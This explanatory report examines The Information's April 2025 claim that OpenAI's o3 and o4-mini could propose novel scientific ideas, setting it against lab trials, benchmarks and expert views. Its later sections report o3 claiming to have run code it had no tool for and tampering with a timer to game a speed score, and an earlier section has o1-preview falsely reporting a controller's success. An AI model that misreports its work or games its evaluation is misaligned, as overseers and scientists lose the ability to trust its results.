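# The Information's April 2025 report that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could propose new scientific ideas

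## What The Information reported, and on what evidence

On April 14, 2025, The Information, a subscription technology news site, published an article by Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati headlined "OpenAI's Latest Breakthrough: AI That Comes Up With New Ideas". They wrote that AI models OpenAI was about to release could connect concepts from different scientific fields and suggest new types of experiments, in areas from nuclear fusion to pathogen detection. OpenAI released the models, called o3 and o4-mini, two days later.

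The claim came from three people who had tested the models and did not have permission to talk about them. Only the opening of the article is free to read. In it, the reporters do not name the models, give the testers' employers or fields, or describe any specific idea that a model produced. The models' names come from other outlets' summaries. The fullest is *OpenAI set to release AI models for innovative problem-solving* (2025), which the finance site Investing.com produced with the help of AI on the day The Information's article appeared.

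OpenAI had already announced o3 in December 2024, and on April 4 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said o3 and o4-mini would be released "probably in a couple of weeks", in a post that Willison (2025) copied to his blog. Palazzolo and Efrati added the claim that the models could propose new scientific ideas.

The Information also had at least one named source. In its April 15 AI newsletter, Palazzolo called Sarah Owens, a molecular biologist at Argonne National Laboratory, "a happy new user of OpenAI's technology" and said she was cited in an article published on Monday, apparently this one. Owens was probably not one of the three testers, who spoke anonymously. Argonne took part in the February AI Jam, where about 1,500 scientists at nine US national laboratories tried OpenAI models such as o3-mini, so Owens's good results may well have come from one of those earlier models.

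### Why a claim about ideas stood out

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grading procedure scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score highly more likely. In the two models' system card, which reports capability and safety tests at release, OpenAI described a long internal chain of thought in which the model learns to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes.

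A developer can set a model 100,000 mathematics problems, easily check the answers, and train the next model on only the correct solutions. The same method works for computer code, which can be checked by running tests. People therefore expected reasoning models to be strongest on problems with verifiable solutions, and *OpenAI set to release AI models for innovative problem-solving* also makes this point.

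A request for a new fusion experiment has no known correct answer. The experiment may take years to run, and two physicists may disagree about whether it deserves funding. The testers were therefore reporting a strength that the training method gave less reason to expect. Some carry-over is plausible, because trying several approaches and discarding the bad ones should also help with brainstorming. But that is a guess about how the models work, and three people's impressions are weak evidence for it.

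### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The testers described cross-field connections, ideas that join findings from fields whose researchers seldom read one another's work. People searched for such connections systematically long before language models existed. The best-known case is from 1986, when Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago and not a physician, found one.

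In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers tighten until blood stops flowing. Swanson searched the medical literature on the syndrome and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. He then searched the literature on those properties of blood for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a software tool for finding such connections, describes these steps. If fish oil changes the blood in the opposite direction from the disease, it might help patients.

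Bekhuis (2006) describes the general method in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. One body of literature links A to B, another links B to C, and no article links A to C. In Swanson's case, A is fish oil, B is the properties of the blood, and C is Raynaud's syndrome. The first two links were already published, and Swanson proposed the third, which he believed was new.

At that point Swanson had a proposal, and his search gave him grounds for calling it new. It was useful because doctors could test it cheaply and patients would benefit if it was right. Nobody had yet confirmed it. Whether an idea has been proposed, is new, is useful and has been confirmed are four separate questions, and a phrase like "comes up with new ideas" doesn't distinguish between them.

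Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College confirmed the idea in a trial of 32 patients, who took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. They then exposed the patients to cold and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47, according to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, benefited, but those whose Raynaud's was secondary to another disease did not. The trial gave stronger evidence for the idea and its limits than further reading could have. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the result as support for his larger point that separate literatures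 can hold knowledge nobody has put together.

A machine able to read everything would certainly turn up candidates, but not necessarily hundreds of discoveries like fish oil. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program listed the things connected to Raynaud's through shared intermediate terms and ranked them by how many terms they shared. Fish oil came 1,025th, and 1,512th under a statistical score that accounts for how often terms appear together. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine by similar reasoning, came 166th on the migraine list and 458th under the statistical score.

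These ranks show how long the list of candidates is. They do not count against Swanson, who had not worked from an open-ended list in either case, and some of the candidates ranked above fish oil may have been worthwhile. A laboratory with money for one trial needs somebody to pick the right candidate, and a longer list does not help with that. Bekhuis considered evaluation a major problem for the builders of such systems, who could ask experts for their opinion or rerun Swanson's old cases, but otherwise had to wait for an experimenter to take an interest.

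### Which of the four claims the article made

Palazzolo and Efrati claim in the free opening that the models proposed ideas. They also claim that the ideas were new, since they describe "new types" of experiments, but they do not explain there how anyone established this. Novelty is hard to judge when an idea connects two fields, because a tester who knows fusion but not materials science may mistake an old idea from materials science for a new one. Swanson could at least point to a literature search.

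The opening is vaguer about whether the ideas were useful. In it, the reporters themselves wrote that AI was "getting good at such brainstorming", which implies ideas of some quality, but they attributed to the testers only the claim that the models could suggest experiments. The more concrete uses are known only from summaries. According to Investing.com's summary, if the models performed as the testers indicated, they could help design and discover new materials or drugs, which might interest Fortune 500 companies, including oil and gas firms and drug developers.

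Amanda Caswell gave two further examples in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s new AI models can now brainstorm scientific breakthroughs*: new ways of detecting pathogens in wastewater and precisely controlled plastic recycling experiments. She credited them to "early adopters", who may have been the three testers, or scientists who had used earlier models.

Neither the opening nor these summaries mention anyone testing a model's suggestion by experiment. The article therefore made the first claim, asserted on the testers' word that the ideas were new, and presented their usefulness as a possibility, but did not claim that any had been confirmed. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on usefulness, saying that top scientists credited the models with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" (Fortune, 2025).

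The three first-hand accounts are still some evidence. People who risk trouble by talking are less likely to be repeating a press release, and these sources had used the models when almost nobody outside OpenAI had. But early testers are seldom a random sample of scientists, and they are more likely to remember an impressive suggestion than a dull one. Without the prompts, the answers and some count of the failures, readers cannot tell whether the models made impressive suggestions often or only once.

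### How the claim changed in retelling

Some outlets covered the story cautiously. In Tech Brew's *AI companies take aim at scientific discovery*, Patrick Kulp wrote that the models "are said to be better" at drawing on different fields, and that some AI researchers doubted the industry's promises about scientific discovery. Investing.com's summary began with similar caution, but its last paragraph dropped the conditional wording and called the release "a significant advancement in AI's ability to brainstorm and generate new ideas".

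EMARKETER's *OpenAI's next AI leap* applied the claim to more models. It listed five expected releases, including three versions of GPT-4.1, and described all five as a shift towards models that can "hypothesize and ideate across disciplines". The GPT-4.1 models are not reasoning models, and Investing.com's summary made the claim only about o3 and o4-mini.

Caswell's piece changed the claim about what the models could do. She wrote that they "aren't even just solving problems; they're inventing new ones entirely". Read literally, this means they invent problems, though she presumably meant solutions or ideas. Finding a good research problem is a scientific skill, but a different one from suggesting an experiment. She also wrote as though it were established that the models could spot gaps in the research literature and design experiments to validate ideas.

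After the launch, the technology news site Beebom wrote that The Information's report "reveals that o3 can blend information from multiple fields like Nikola Tesla". The comparison may come from the paywalled text. Beebom's sentence leaves out the three anonymous testers, so their assessment reads as a finding about the model.

### The $20,000 price

Caswell also reported a rumoured price of $20,000 a month for enterprise use. Beebom wrote that OpenAI reportedly thought the model's capabilities justified such a tier, for what it called "PhD-level AI". Such a price suggests that OpenAI expected companies to pay a scientist's salary or more for the model's ideas.

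The figure comes from an earlier article in The Information, published in March 2025, about a different product. According to Slashdot's summary, *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents*, OpenAI was planning three tiers of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents for "high-income knowledge workers" would cost $2,000 a month, agents for software development $10,000, and PhD-level research agents $20,000. The Decoder, an AI news site, said the plan was based on information shared with investors. OpenAI expected agents to bring in 20 to 25 percent of its revenue eventually. Beebom's wording suggests that the April article itself may have connected the figure to the new models, but the $20,000 was a planned price for research agents, not for o3.

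OpenAI released the models on April 16. It gave ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Team subscribers access that day and said Enterprise and Edu customers would get it a week later (OpenAI, 2025). Developers could use both models through OpenAI's API, though some had to verify their organisations first. Free users could try o4-mini by selecting "Think" before sending a question. The Pro plan cost $200 a month, a hundredth of the rumoured price, and cheaper plans also included o3. Scientists who doubted the three testers could therefore try the released models on their own research questions within days of the article.

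## What national laboratory scientists had found with earlier models

Scientists at the US national laboratories began trying OpenAI's reasoning models on their own research seven months before The Information's article appeared. In September 2024, researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Michigan tested o1-preview, the first of these models. In February 2025, scientists tried newer models at the AI Jam. Neither trial included o3 or o4-mini, so the results cannot show how good those two models were, but they illustrate what a scientist's praise for a reasoning model's ideas can be based on and what happened when somebody checked those ideas.

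### The o1-preview study

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, while some Los Alamos staff were at a research meeting in Michigan, and they decided to test it. Almost twenty researchers each chose a meaningful technical problem and tried to solve it with the model. They started the day after the release and had five and a half days, though most took only three working days. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) describes 16 of these problems.

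The participants scored the model from 1 to 5 on five questions: whether it helped with novel advances, how much time it saved, how good the solution was, how strong it was as a colleague, and how important access to it was. On the novelty scale, 5 meant a groundbreaking idea, 3 a somewhat innovative one that built largely on existing work, and 2 one that mostly repeated known approaches.

Participants generally found the ideas modestly novel, with some important exceptions. They were happier with the solutions, which they rated acceptable or better in 80% of projects and strong or better in 40%. Most compared the model to a master's or PhD student, and nearly all said it made them significantly more productive. Novelty, the measure closest to what The Information's testers later claimed, was one of the weaker results.

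All these scores are rough. Pruet and colleagues wrote that the study was "not intended as a rigorous or statistically defensible examination", and they designed the scales without help from survey experts. The researchers chose their own problems and scored their own results. Some were trying to reproduce answers they already knew and left the novelty score blank.

Because the novelty question asked whether the model *helped* with novel advances, a researcher could have the new idea and still give the model a high score. Something like this happened in a project on nuclear criticality safety, where the researcher wanted a statistical justification for a formula that laboratories already used. The model didn't offer one, but an equation in one of its answers looked enough like the formula for the researcher to guess that the two were connected. The model then proved the guess right almost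 instantly, in a way the researcher would not have thought of at first.

### The fusion capsule

One participant asked o1-preview to design a double-shell target for inertial confinement fusion. In this kind of fusion, lasers squeeze a small capsule of fuel until atomic nuclei fuse and release neutrons, so the number of neutrons measures how well a design works. In a double-shell target, an outer shell flies inwards and hits an inner shell that holds the fuel. The participant chose this type of target because it was obscure enough to make the model reason instead of relying on what it had learned in training.

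In the first prompt, the participant cited a 2018 paper on double-shell capsules and asked which materials and layer thicknesses the first experiment should use, adding that the lasers would strike the capsule directly, unlike in the paper. In a second prompt, the participant asked for the shape of the laser pulse as a list of times and a list of the laser power at each time. The participant ran the design through Helios, a one-dimensional physics simulation, and told the model how many neutrons the design had produced, with a comment such as "disappointing". The participant then said that yields over 10<sup>17</sup> were possible and asked for a better design, with reasons for each change.

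The participant ran about ten simulations for each case and did the same with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the new reasoning training. Both models reached designs yielding near or above 10<sup>16</sup> neutrons. In several rounds along the way, each model proposed changes that drastically cut the yield, although its explanations had predicted an increase.

The participant had previously worked on such designs with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses earlier results to choose the most promising design to try next. That work had reached well over 10<sup>18</sup> neutrons, at least a hundred times as many as the language models' designs in the best cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because the optimiser's relatively early runs had reached only 10<sup>17</sup>. But o1-preview's designs were not substantially better than GPT-4o's.

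Its explanations were more impressive, but the participant also saw a danger in them. o1-preview once recommended adding a heavy element to the capsule's outer layer, saying that the layer would then emit more X-rays and that this would reduce preheat, the early warming of the fuel that makes it harder to compress. In fact, more X-rays would warm the fuel more. GPT-4o made a different mistake about preheat, writing that gold would increase it and so improve compression.

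The participant wrote that a physicist would spot such errors at once, but someone with only some expertise could easily miss them. The participant had a decent but rusty background in the field, below PhD level, and was unsure whether another of GPT-4o's claims was true. Still, the participant was "very impressed" and thought o1-preview could become very useful to fusion designers as a "smart sounding board".

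This matters for The Information's report, which named nuclear fusion as a field where the new models could suggest experiments. Here, a model impressed a scientist even though its designs were no better than its predecessor's. The simulation showed this within about ten tries. Without it, the scientist could have judged the model only by its explanations, which sounded like a professional designer's.

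A control theory project went worse. The participant asked for a way to stabilise a system in which the effect of the controls changes direction unpredictably over time. He had solved this problem himself in 2012, and the model had not seen his publications. After several failures, o1-preview reported that one controller had worked from all 100 starting points. He ran its code, and the system went out of control. When he told the model, it attributed the failure to numerical errors and rewrote the simulation, but the new version failed in the same way. He described o1-preview as combining a postdoc's memorised knowledge with a confused undergraduate's grasp of the details.

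### Ideas that joined two fields

Two of the 16 challenges came closer to the cross-field connections that The Information's testers described. In one, a researcher used o1-preview to work on quantum algorithms for simulating seismic waves. Pruet and colleagues wrote that the model efficiently combined concepts from quantum computing and seismology and showed potential to help with novel advances. It made frequent calculation errors, but the researcher estimated that it sped up drafting a paper about thirtyfold. However, the model helped to work out a connection that the researcher had already chosen, whereas Swanson's contribution in the fish oil case was to find one.

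The other project asked how AI might affect the growth of knowledge. Here the AI model contributed more of the connection, quickly leading the researcher to economic growth models in which new knowledge depends on the existing stock. The researcher then asked it to help build a second kind of model, in which concepts are points in a network. The points form islands, with dense links within each and only rare links between them.

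They considered three hypotheses about what makes knowledge grow:

- the number of direct links between concepts;
- the number of concepts connected by any path, however long;
- the same number, but with long paths counting for less.

The first did not fit the data, according to the model's estimates. Under the other two, most of the islands join up at a certain threshold, and just below it a few more links between distant fields would speed up growth sharply. If that is right, an AI that made such links could cause a sudden jump in scientific productivity.

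The idea is attractive, and the researcher planned to include the results in a paper. The hypotheses drew on earlier work by Evans and Sourati as well as the model's suggestions, so it is hard to tell how much of the idea came from the model. The model also made some mathematical mistakes but fixed them when the researcher pointed them out. The researcher estimated that the project took a few days instead of the weeks needed to learn the separate fields, which is a real benefit but not the same as producing a new idea.

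In one materials project, a researcher wanted to make an alloy of hafnium, niobium, tantalum, titanium and zirconium tougher and less likely to break apart under shock. The model summarised the literature and suggested changes to the alloy's microscopic structure. The suggestions were useful but not novel, though someone who didn't know the literature could well have mistaken them for new ideas.

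### The AI Jam

The AI Jam on February 28, 2025 was much larger. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports that the scientists asked over 4,000 research questions and wrote more than 20,000 prompts. Their subjects included natural pesticides, power grid security, nuclear energy and weather prediction. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) said participants used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so not all of the day's good results can be credited to OpenAI's models.

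Many participants wanted help with their existing work. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory's synchrotron, which produces intense X-rays for studying materials, looked especially for ways to save time, improve data analysis and run detailed simulations, according to the lab's *It's Time to Jam*. Such uses can be valuable even if they involve no new scientific idea.

The organisers collected the material for a proper assessment. Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) required participants to record their prompts and the models' outputs, and let them bring other AI models for comparison. OpenAI's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) promised a follow-up report on the findings. The totals OpenAI published after the event only count activity and do not include how many of the 4,000 questions got a good answer or a new idea.

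Argonne had already held a smaller session on November 1, 2024, where its researchers had 180 conversations with o1-preview. *EAIRA* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI models as research assistants, reports that 82% of the researchers considered such models "very important" or "critical" to their team's success, and that 51% compared the models to PhD students or postdocs. The ratings did not show which scientific skills the model was good or bad at.

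### Which models produced the report's examples

The two Argonne sessions matter because some examples in coverage of The Information's report may have come from people who used these earlier models. The wastewater and plastic recycling examples in Tom's Guide match the work of Argonne scientists. Sarah Owens, whom The Information's newsletter named, works on detecting pathogens in wastewater. Massimiliano Delferro, a chemist, works on polymer deconstruction, or breaking plastics down into useful smaller molecules.

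Most likely, the full article quoted Argonne scientists about models they had already used, and Tom's Guide applied their examples to o3 and o4-mini. But this is an inference from matching subjects. Argonne scientists could have had early access to the new models, and The Information's free opening linked pathogen detection in general to the models about to launch.

If the wastewater and plastics examples did come from earlier models, they are not evidence about o3. They would also make the "breakthrough" in the headline look more gradual, because scientists would have been getting such suggestions from models already on sale. This affects the fusion example less, because the reporters attributed it directly to the three people who had tested the new models.

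### A physicist's results from the AI Jam

The best-documented results from the AI Jam came from Weiguo Yin, a theoretical physicist at Brookhaven who had doubted that AI could do much in his field. He first gave one of his unpublished manuscripts to o3-mini-high, a version of o3-mini set to reason for longer, and asked it to redo the derivations.

The manuscript was about a chain of atoms that act as tiny magnets, each with a second magnet attached to its side. In a magnetic field, the chain can flip direction within a very narrow range of temperatures. As Yin (2025), in *Site-decorated model for unconventional frustrated magnets*, explained, his original equation for the flipping temperature was, in slightly simplified notation,

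$$e^{-2J/T} = \frac{\sinh\left((b-a)h/T\right)}{\sinh\left((b+a)h/T\right)}$$

Here *T* is the temperature in energy units, *h* is the magnetic field, *a* and *b* are the strengths of the chain magnets and the attached magnets, and *J* describes how strongly the two kinds prefer to point in opposite directions. The model first produced a much longer expression. Yin then asked whether it could put *J* only on the left and the two magnet strengths on the right. After 25 seconds it gave him

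$$\tanh(J/T) = \frac{\tanh(ah/T)}{\tanh(bh/T)}$$

The two equations are equivalent by standard identities, but the second is easier to understand. Its left side is always less than 1, so one can see immediately that the flip requires the attached magnets to be stronger than the chain magnets. Yin called the second equation "astonishingly elegant" and used it in the published paper.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Physicist Teams with AI to Solve a Decades-old Physics Maze* also describes this episode, but it makes the model look more independent than it was by leaving out the long first answer and Yin's request. Yin told the model what form to look for, and the model did the algebra.

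He went on to a harder problem, the one-dimensional frustrated Potts model. In this model, each atom in a chain has a "spin" that can point in any of *q* directions. The atom interacts with its nearest neighbours with strength *J*<sub>1</sub> and with its next-nearest neighbours with strength *J*<sub>2</sub>, and the two interactions may favour different spin directions. Physicists had solved the case of two directions in the 1960s, but even the case of three had remained unsolved.

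The usual method uses a transfer matrix, a table of weights for moving from one pair of neighbouring spins to the next pair along the chain. Its largest eigenvalue gives the chain's energy, entropy and other thermal properties. If each spin can point in three directions, there are nine possible pairs, so the matrix is nine by nine. With *q* directions it is *q*<sup>2</sup> by *q*<sup>2</sup>.

With Yin's help, o3-mini-high used the problem's symmetry to solve the three-direction case in one day. It often made mistakes, which Yin had to catch quickly, and he ruled out wrong approaches even when he didn't know the right one. He then compared the solution with the known one for two directions, saw a pattern, and proved a result for any number of directions. In *Exact Solution of the Frustrated Potts Model with Next-Nearest-Neighbor Interactions*, Yin (2025) showed that the relevant part of the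 matrix always reduces to a two-by-two matrix. No direction is special, so the only thing that matters about a pair of spins is whether they match.

The solution also showed that the chain is equivalent to a simpler one, in which *J*<sub>2</sub> acts between nearest neighbours and *J*<sub>1</sub> acts like a magnetic field. This is easiest to see when each spin has two possible directions. A new spin can then represent each neighbouring pair, pointing up if the two spins match and down if they don't. *J*<sub>1</sub> favours one direction for every new spin, as a field would. Two original spins that are two places apart match exactly when the two new spins between them agree, so *J*<sub>2</sub> now links nearest neighbours.

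Yin's Potts result passes more of the tests than anything in the o1-preview study. It was new, he proved it, and *Physical Review B* published it. Brookhaven says the result has already helped in work with the laboratory's experimental groups. But Yin chose the problem, corrected the model's errors and found the general proof, while the model worked out the special case that revealed the pattern. The problem was also mathematical, and reasoning models had the most relevant training for that kind of work.

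## The released models: OpenAI's claims, test results and expert reactions

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it repeated part of what The Information's testers had said, but only about o3. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that early testers had emphasised o3's "ability to generate and critically evaluate novel hypotheses", particularly in biology, mathematics and engineering. It recommended o4-mini for its speed, low cost and strength in mathematics, coding and visual tasks, and did not mention hypotheses in describing that model.

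OpenAI was also less specific than the press had been. Its launch post doesn't mention nuclear fusion, drug discovery or materials science, all of which Tom's Guide had listed. But OpenAI added that o3 could evaluate hypotheses as well as generate them. If so, evaluation may be the more valuable skill, because choosing among candidates was the hard part of earlier searches for connections between fields.

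Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called o3 and o4-mini the first models that "top scientists" had credited with good, useful and novel ideas, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*. Whether they were the first is hard to check, because it depends on how good an idea has to be to count. Some participants in the o1-preview study had already reported novel ideas, as exceptions to a generally modest record.

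OpenAI did not name any of these scientists or describe their ideas in the launch post or the system card. In the livestreamed demonstration, according to Kahn, o3 analysed a photo of a physics poster from 2015, searched the web for more recent research and compared the results. A physicist might well find this kind of literature search useful, but it does not show o3 proposing a new idea.

OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-5 Pro, had correctly predicted the result of an unpublished experiment by the immunologist Derya Unutmaz on immune cells that kill lymphoma cells. Unutmaz had received a ChatGPT Pro grant, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Frontier Models for Frontier Science with Prof. Derya Unutmaz*, so he was not a disinterested judge. But other immunologists can at least examine a prediction like that, and OpenAI offered nothing comparable for o3 at launch.

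### Tests of science and mathematics

Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, which was the closest OpenAI came to measuring the quality of the model's ideas. OpenAI said o3 did especially well in programming, consulting and "creative ideation". It did not give a separate score for ideation, or say how many experts took part and what they counted as a major error. The 20% is relative, so if o1 made ten major errors on a set of tasks, o3 made eight. A model could make fewer errors by being more careful, without having better ideas.

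OpenAI tested the models' mathematics on the 2025 AIME, an American contest for secondary-school students. With access to Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% and o3 98.4%, though OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools. It also reported that, on this exam, o3 performed better for its cost than o1, and o4-mini better than o3-mini.

On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, o3 did slightly worse than o3-mini-high, and o4-mini scored almost twice as high as o3, according to a post by Johannes Schmitt that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in his AI newsletter article *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*. So o3, whose hypotheses the early testers praised, was not clearly better than o4-mini at mathematics. Knowledge may have mattered more, since a model needs to know something about two fields to connect them. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, o3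 answered 49% correctly and o4-mini only 20%.

One test in the system card is closer to laboratory work. OpenAI took 108 questions about published laboratory protocols, each with a serious error inserted, described the failed result and asked the models how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs answered the same questions. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the consensus, and only an o3 with web browsing and without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests beat the median. Mowshowitz gives o3's score as 43%, up from 28%. That is real progress in troubleshooting, a skill that anyone proposing experiments needs, but these questions had known answers.

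OpenAI itself said the models "perform poorly" on open-ended research tasks. In one such test, PaperBench, a model must replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, writing the code and running the experiments. o4-mini scored 24%, o1 23% and o3 18%. The o3 result is surprising for a model that OpenAI promoted as a research partner, though replicating a paper takes a lot of coding and no new hypothesis.

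OpenAI also concluded that neither model reached its "High" capability threshold in any of the three categories it tracks: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The threshold concerns danger, so a model could stay below it and still have excellent ideas about fusion. In biology, a model reaches the threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating *known* biological threats, and OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

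None of these tests measured whether an idea was new. The "Ideation" category in one biological test covers the first stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI graded the accuracy of the answers against a rubric, which would not have included a proposal that nobody had thought of.

### Confident false statements

OpenAI did measure how often the models made things up. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) gives results for SimpleQA and for PersonQA, which asks about publicly available facts about people:

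| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 got more answers right than o1 but hallucinated about twice as often. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, but said the cause needed more research. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge.

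The figures fit that explanation. On SimpleQA, o3's accuracy and hallucination rates add up to 100%, which suggests that both are shares of all the questions. If PersonQA works the same way, o1 answered about 63% of the questions and o3 about 92%. o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher, apparently because it guessed on questions that o1 left unanswered.

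Guessing is a serious problem in a model that proposes experiments. Swanson's fish oil idea depended on two published findings from separate fields. If a model invents one of the two, the idea loses its support, and a scientist who knows only the other field may not notice until the experiment fails. The idea can even look more original, because a literature search will not find earlier work linking a real finding to an invented one. PersonQA does not measure how often models invent findings in biology or physics, but its results are a reason to check every premise.

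A model can also describe checks that it never ran. Transluce, a group that studies AI models, tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no tool for running code. In 71 conversations, the model wrote that it had run code on its own laptop, according to posts that Mowshowitz reproduced. When one user asked for a random prime number, o3 gave a number divisible by 3 and described the test it had supposedly run. A scientist who asked this version whether a simulation supported an experiment it had proposed could have received made-up results.

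Even when o3 did run code, its results needed checking. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asked it to make a computer program run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

### What early users thought

Many early users were impressed, though often for reasons other than the models' ideas. Mowshowitz described o3 as a "modestly more intelligent model" whose main advantage was its use of tools. It could search the web, run code and analyse images while reasoning, and it was good at deciding when to do so. He expected to use it for most of his questions, despite its hallucinations.

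Better tool use could help a model connect fields, because it can search for papers from an unfamiliar field and check whether someone has already proposed the same idea. But a model can find the right details without producing an insight. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics. One of his examples was a question about why David Burliuk's early paintings sell for more than his late ones. Mowshowitz found o3's answers to Cowen's questions rich in references but "all very obvious ones at heart".

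One of Mowshowitz's readers checked a reference in the Burliuk answer. The model had written that people reportedly used the early canvases to patch chicken coops, but the page it cited said that chickens had damaged the paintings.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, also put the most emphasis on tool use. In *OpenAI's o3*, published in Interconnects, he called the model's intelligence "spiky", meaning it was astonishing on some requests and failed on others that older models handled easily. He estimated, from impressions rather than measurements, that it succeeded 60 to 70% of the time, against about 95% for o1-pro, a slower and more expensive version of o1.

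Lambert suggested that training had caused the invented actions. If the grading procedure sometimes mistook a fake tool call for a real one, the model would have been rewarded for faking it and learned to do it again. He also speculated that OpenAI had used other language models as graders, in addition to checking mathematics and code. That would matter for The Information's claim, because an AI grader can score answers to questions with no known solution, such as requests for a new experiment. But such a grader would also reward answers that merely sounded right. If Lambert's guess is correct, the same change in training could have made o3 both better at brainstorming and less truthful.

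The most relevant praise came from Nick Cammarata, who said he spent many hours a week discussing ideas for AI research with AI models. Earlier models sometimes produced an interesting idea but could not answer questions about it, and he concluded that they were "just saying words". With o3, the ideas felt real and he could question the model about them. He was struck that it produced a good idea in ten seconds and cited nine papers. He thought the model couldn't simply have memorised the answers, because he had chosen an unusual subject, new ways to train models using what researchers know about their inner workings.

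Cammarata had used o3 for only ten minutes when he praised it. He thought its research taste was not great and expected its average idea to be worse than his own for at least another year. But he wrote that it might still beat him if it could run experiments a thousand times faster. Speed could plausibly make a model with mediocre taste useful, at least in AI research, where many experiments are just computer programs. It would help much less in a field where each experiment takes months.

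The mathematician Daniel Litt tried o3 on advanced mathematics to see how much it added to what one could find with Google. According to Mowshowitz's summary, o3 was excellent when the problem called for a tool it had, but when it had to reason without one, it hallucinated a lot and added little. This result is less encouraging than Cammarata's, and mathematics is one of the three fields in which OpenAI said early testers had praised o3's hypotheses.

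### The case from OpenAI's leaders

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told *Nature* in May 2025 that there was "significant evidence that the models are capable of discovering novel insights", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*. He said a model first builds a picture of the world from huge amounts of data, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to reason on that basis. He considered this a form of reasoning, though not necessarily the human kind. He gives no example of a novel insight in the excerpts that The Decoder quotes.

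The Decoder also mentioned a contrary paper, which suggests that reasoning training adds no new capabilities and only helps models apply what they already know more efficiently. Even if that is right, it doesn't rule out connections across fields. Swanson did not need new facts to connect fish oil and Raynaud's, and a model that used its existing knowledge more efficiently might make more such connections.

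Pachocki did not think the models could work as independent scientists. Briefly's *'AI models are capable of novel research'* quotes him as saying that a model was still "only an assistant that needs constant guidance". His best example of unsupervised work was OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, which could produce something useful after working alone for 10 or 20 minutes. He expected substantial progress towards autonomous research by the end of the decade.

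Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded more cautious than Brockman. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) reports that in early June he said he would bet that agents would start to help discover new knowledge "next year", and only "in some limited cases". Days later he wrote that 2026 would probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights", according to Fortune (2025). These forecasts are odd if o3 was already producing good, novel ideas in April. Altman may have meant systems that find insights on their own, while Brockman meant suggestions that a scientist picks out of a conversation.

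Kenneth Stanley of the AI science company Lila Sciences, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, thought that generating creative hypotheses was harder than getting models to act as agents, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman predicts AI will discover new ideas*. If he is right, o3's skill with tools is little evidence of the quality of its hypotheses.

### Can experts agree on what is novel and useful?

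Brockman's statement prompted the research organisation RAND to publish *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025). The commentary argues that experts are unlikely to agree soon on whether language models make discoveries, because "novel" and "useful" are so subjective. A correct new result is fairly easy to produce by combining known facts in a short logical chain. Producing one that matters is harder, and researchers judge what matters partly by beauty and fashion. Some experts will therefore call a model's answer groundbreaking while others call it obvious, and outsiders will struggle to tell who is right.

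The commentary concedes that some cases would be clearer. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and a laboratory can confirm a prediction. But a correct proof may be of no interest to anyone, so such checks work best when people have agreed beforehand on what would count as useful. Mathematicians already know which famous open problems matter, so a proof of one would be important as well as correct. Many practical problems also have agreed goals. Fusion researchers want more neutrons from a capsule, and doctors treating Raynaud's want blood to keep flowing for longer in the cold. RAND's argument is stronger for suggestions like those The Information's testers described, which were promising experiments that nobody had run.

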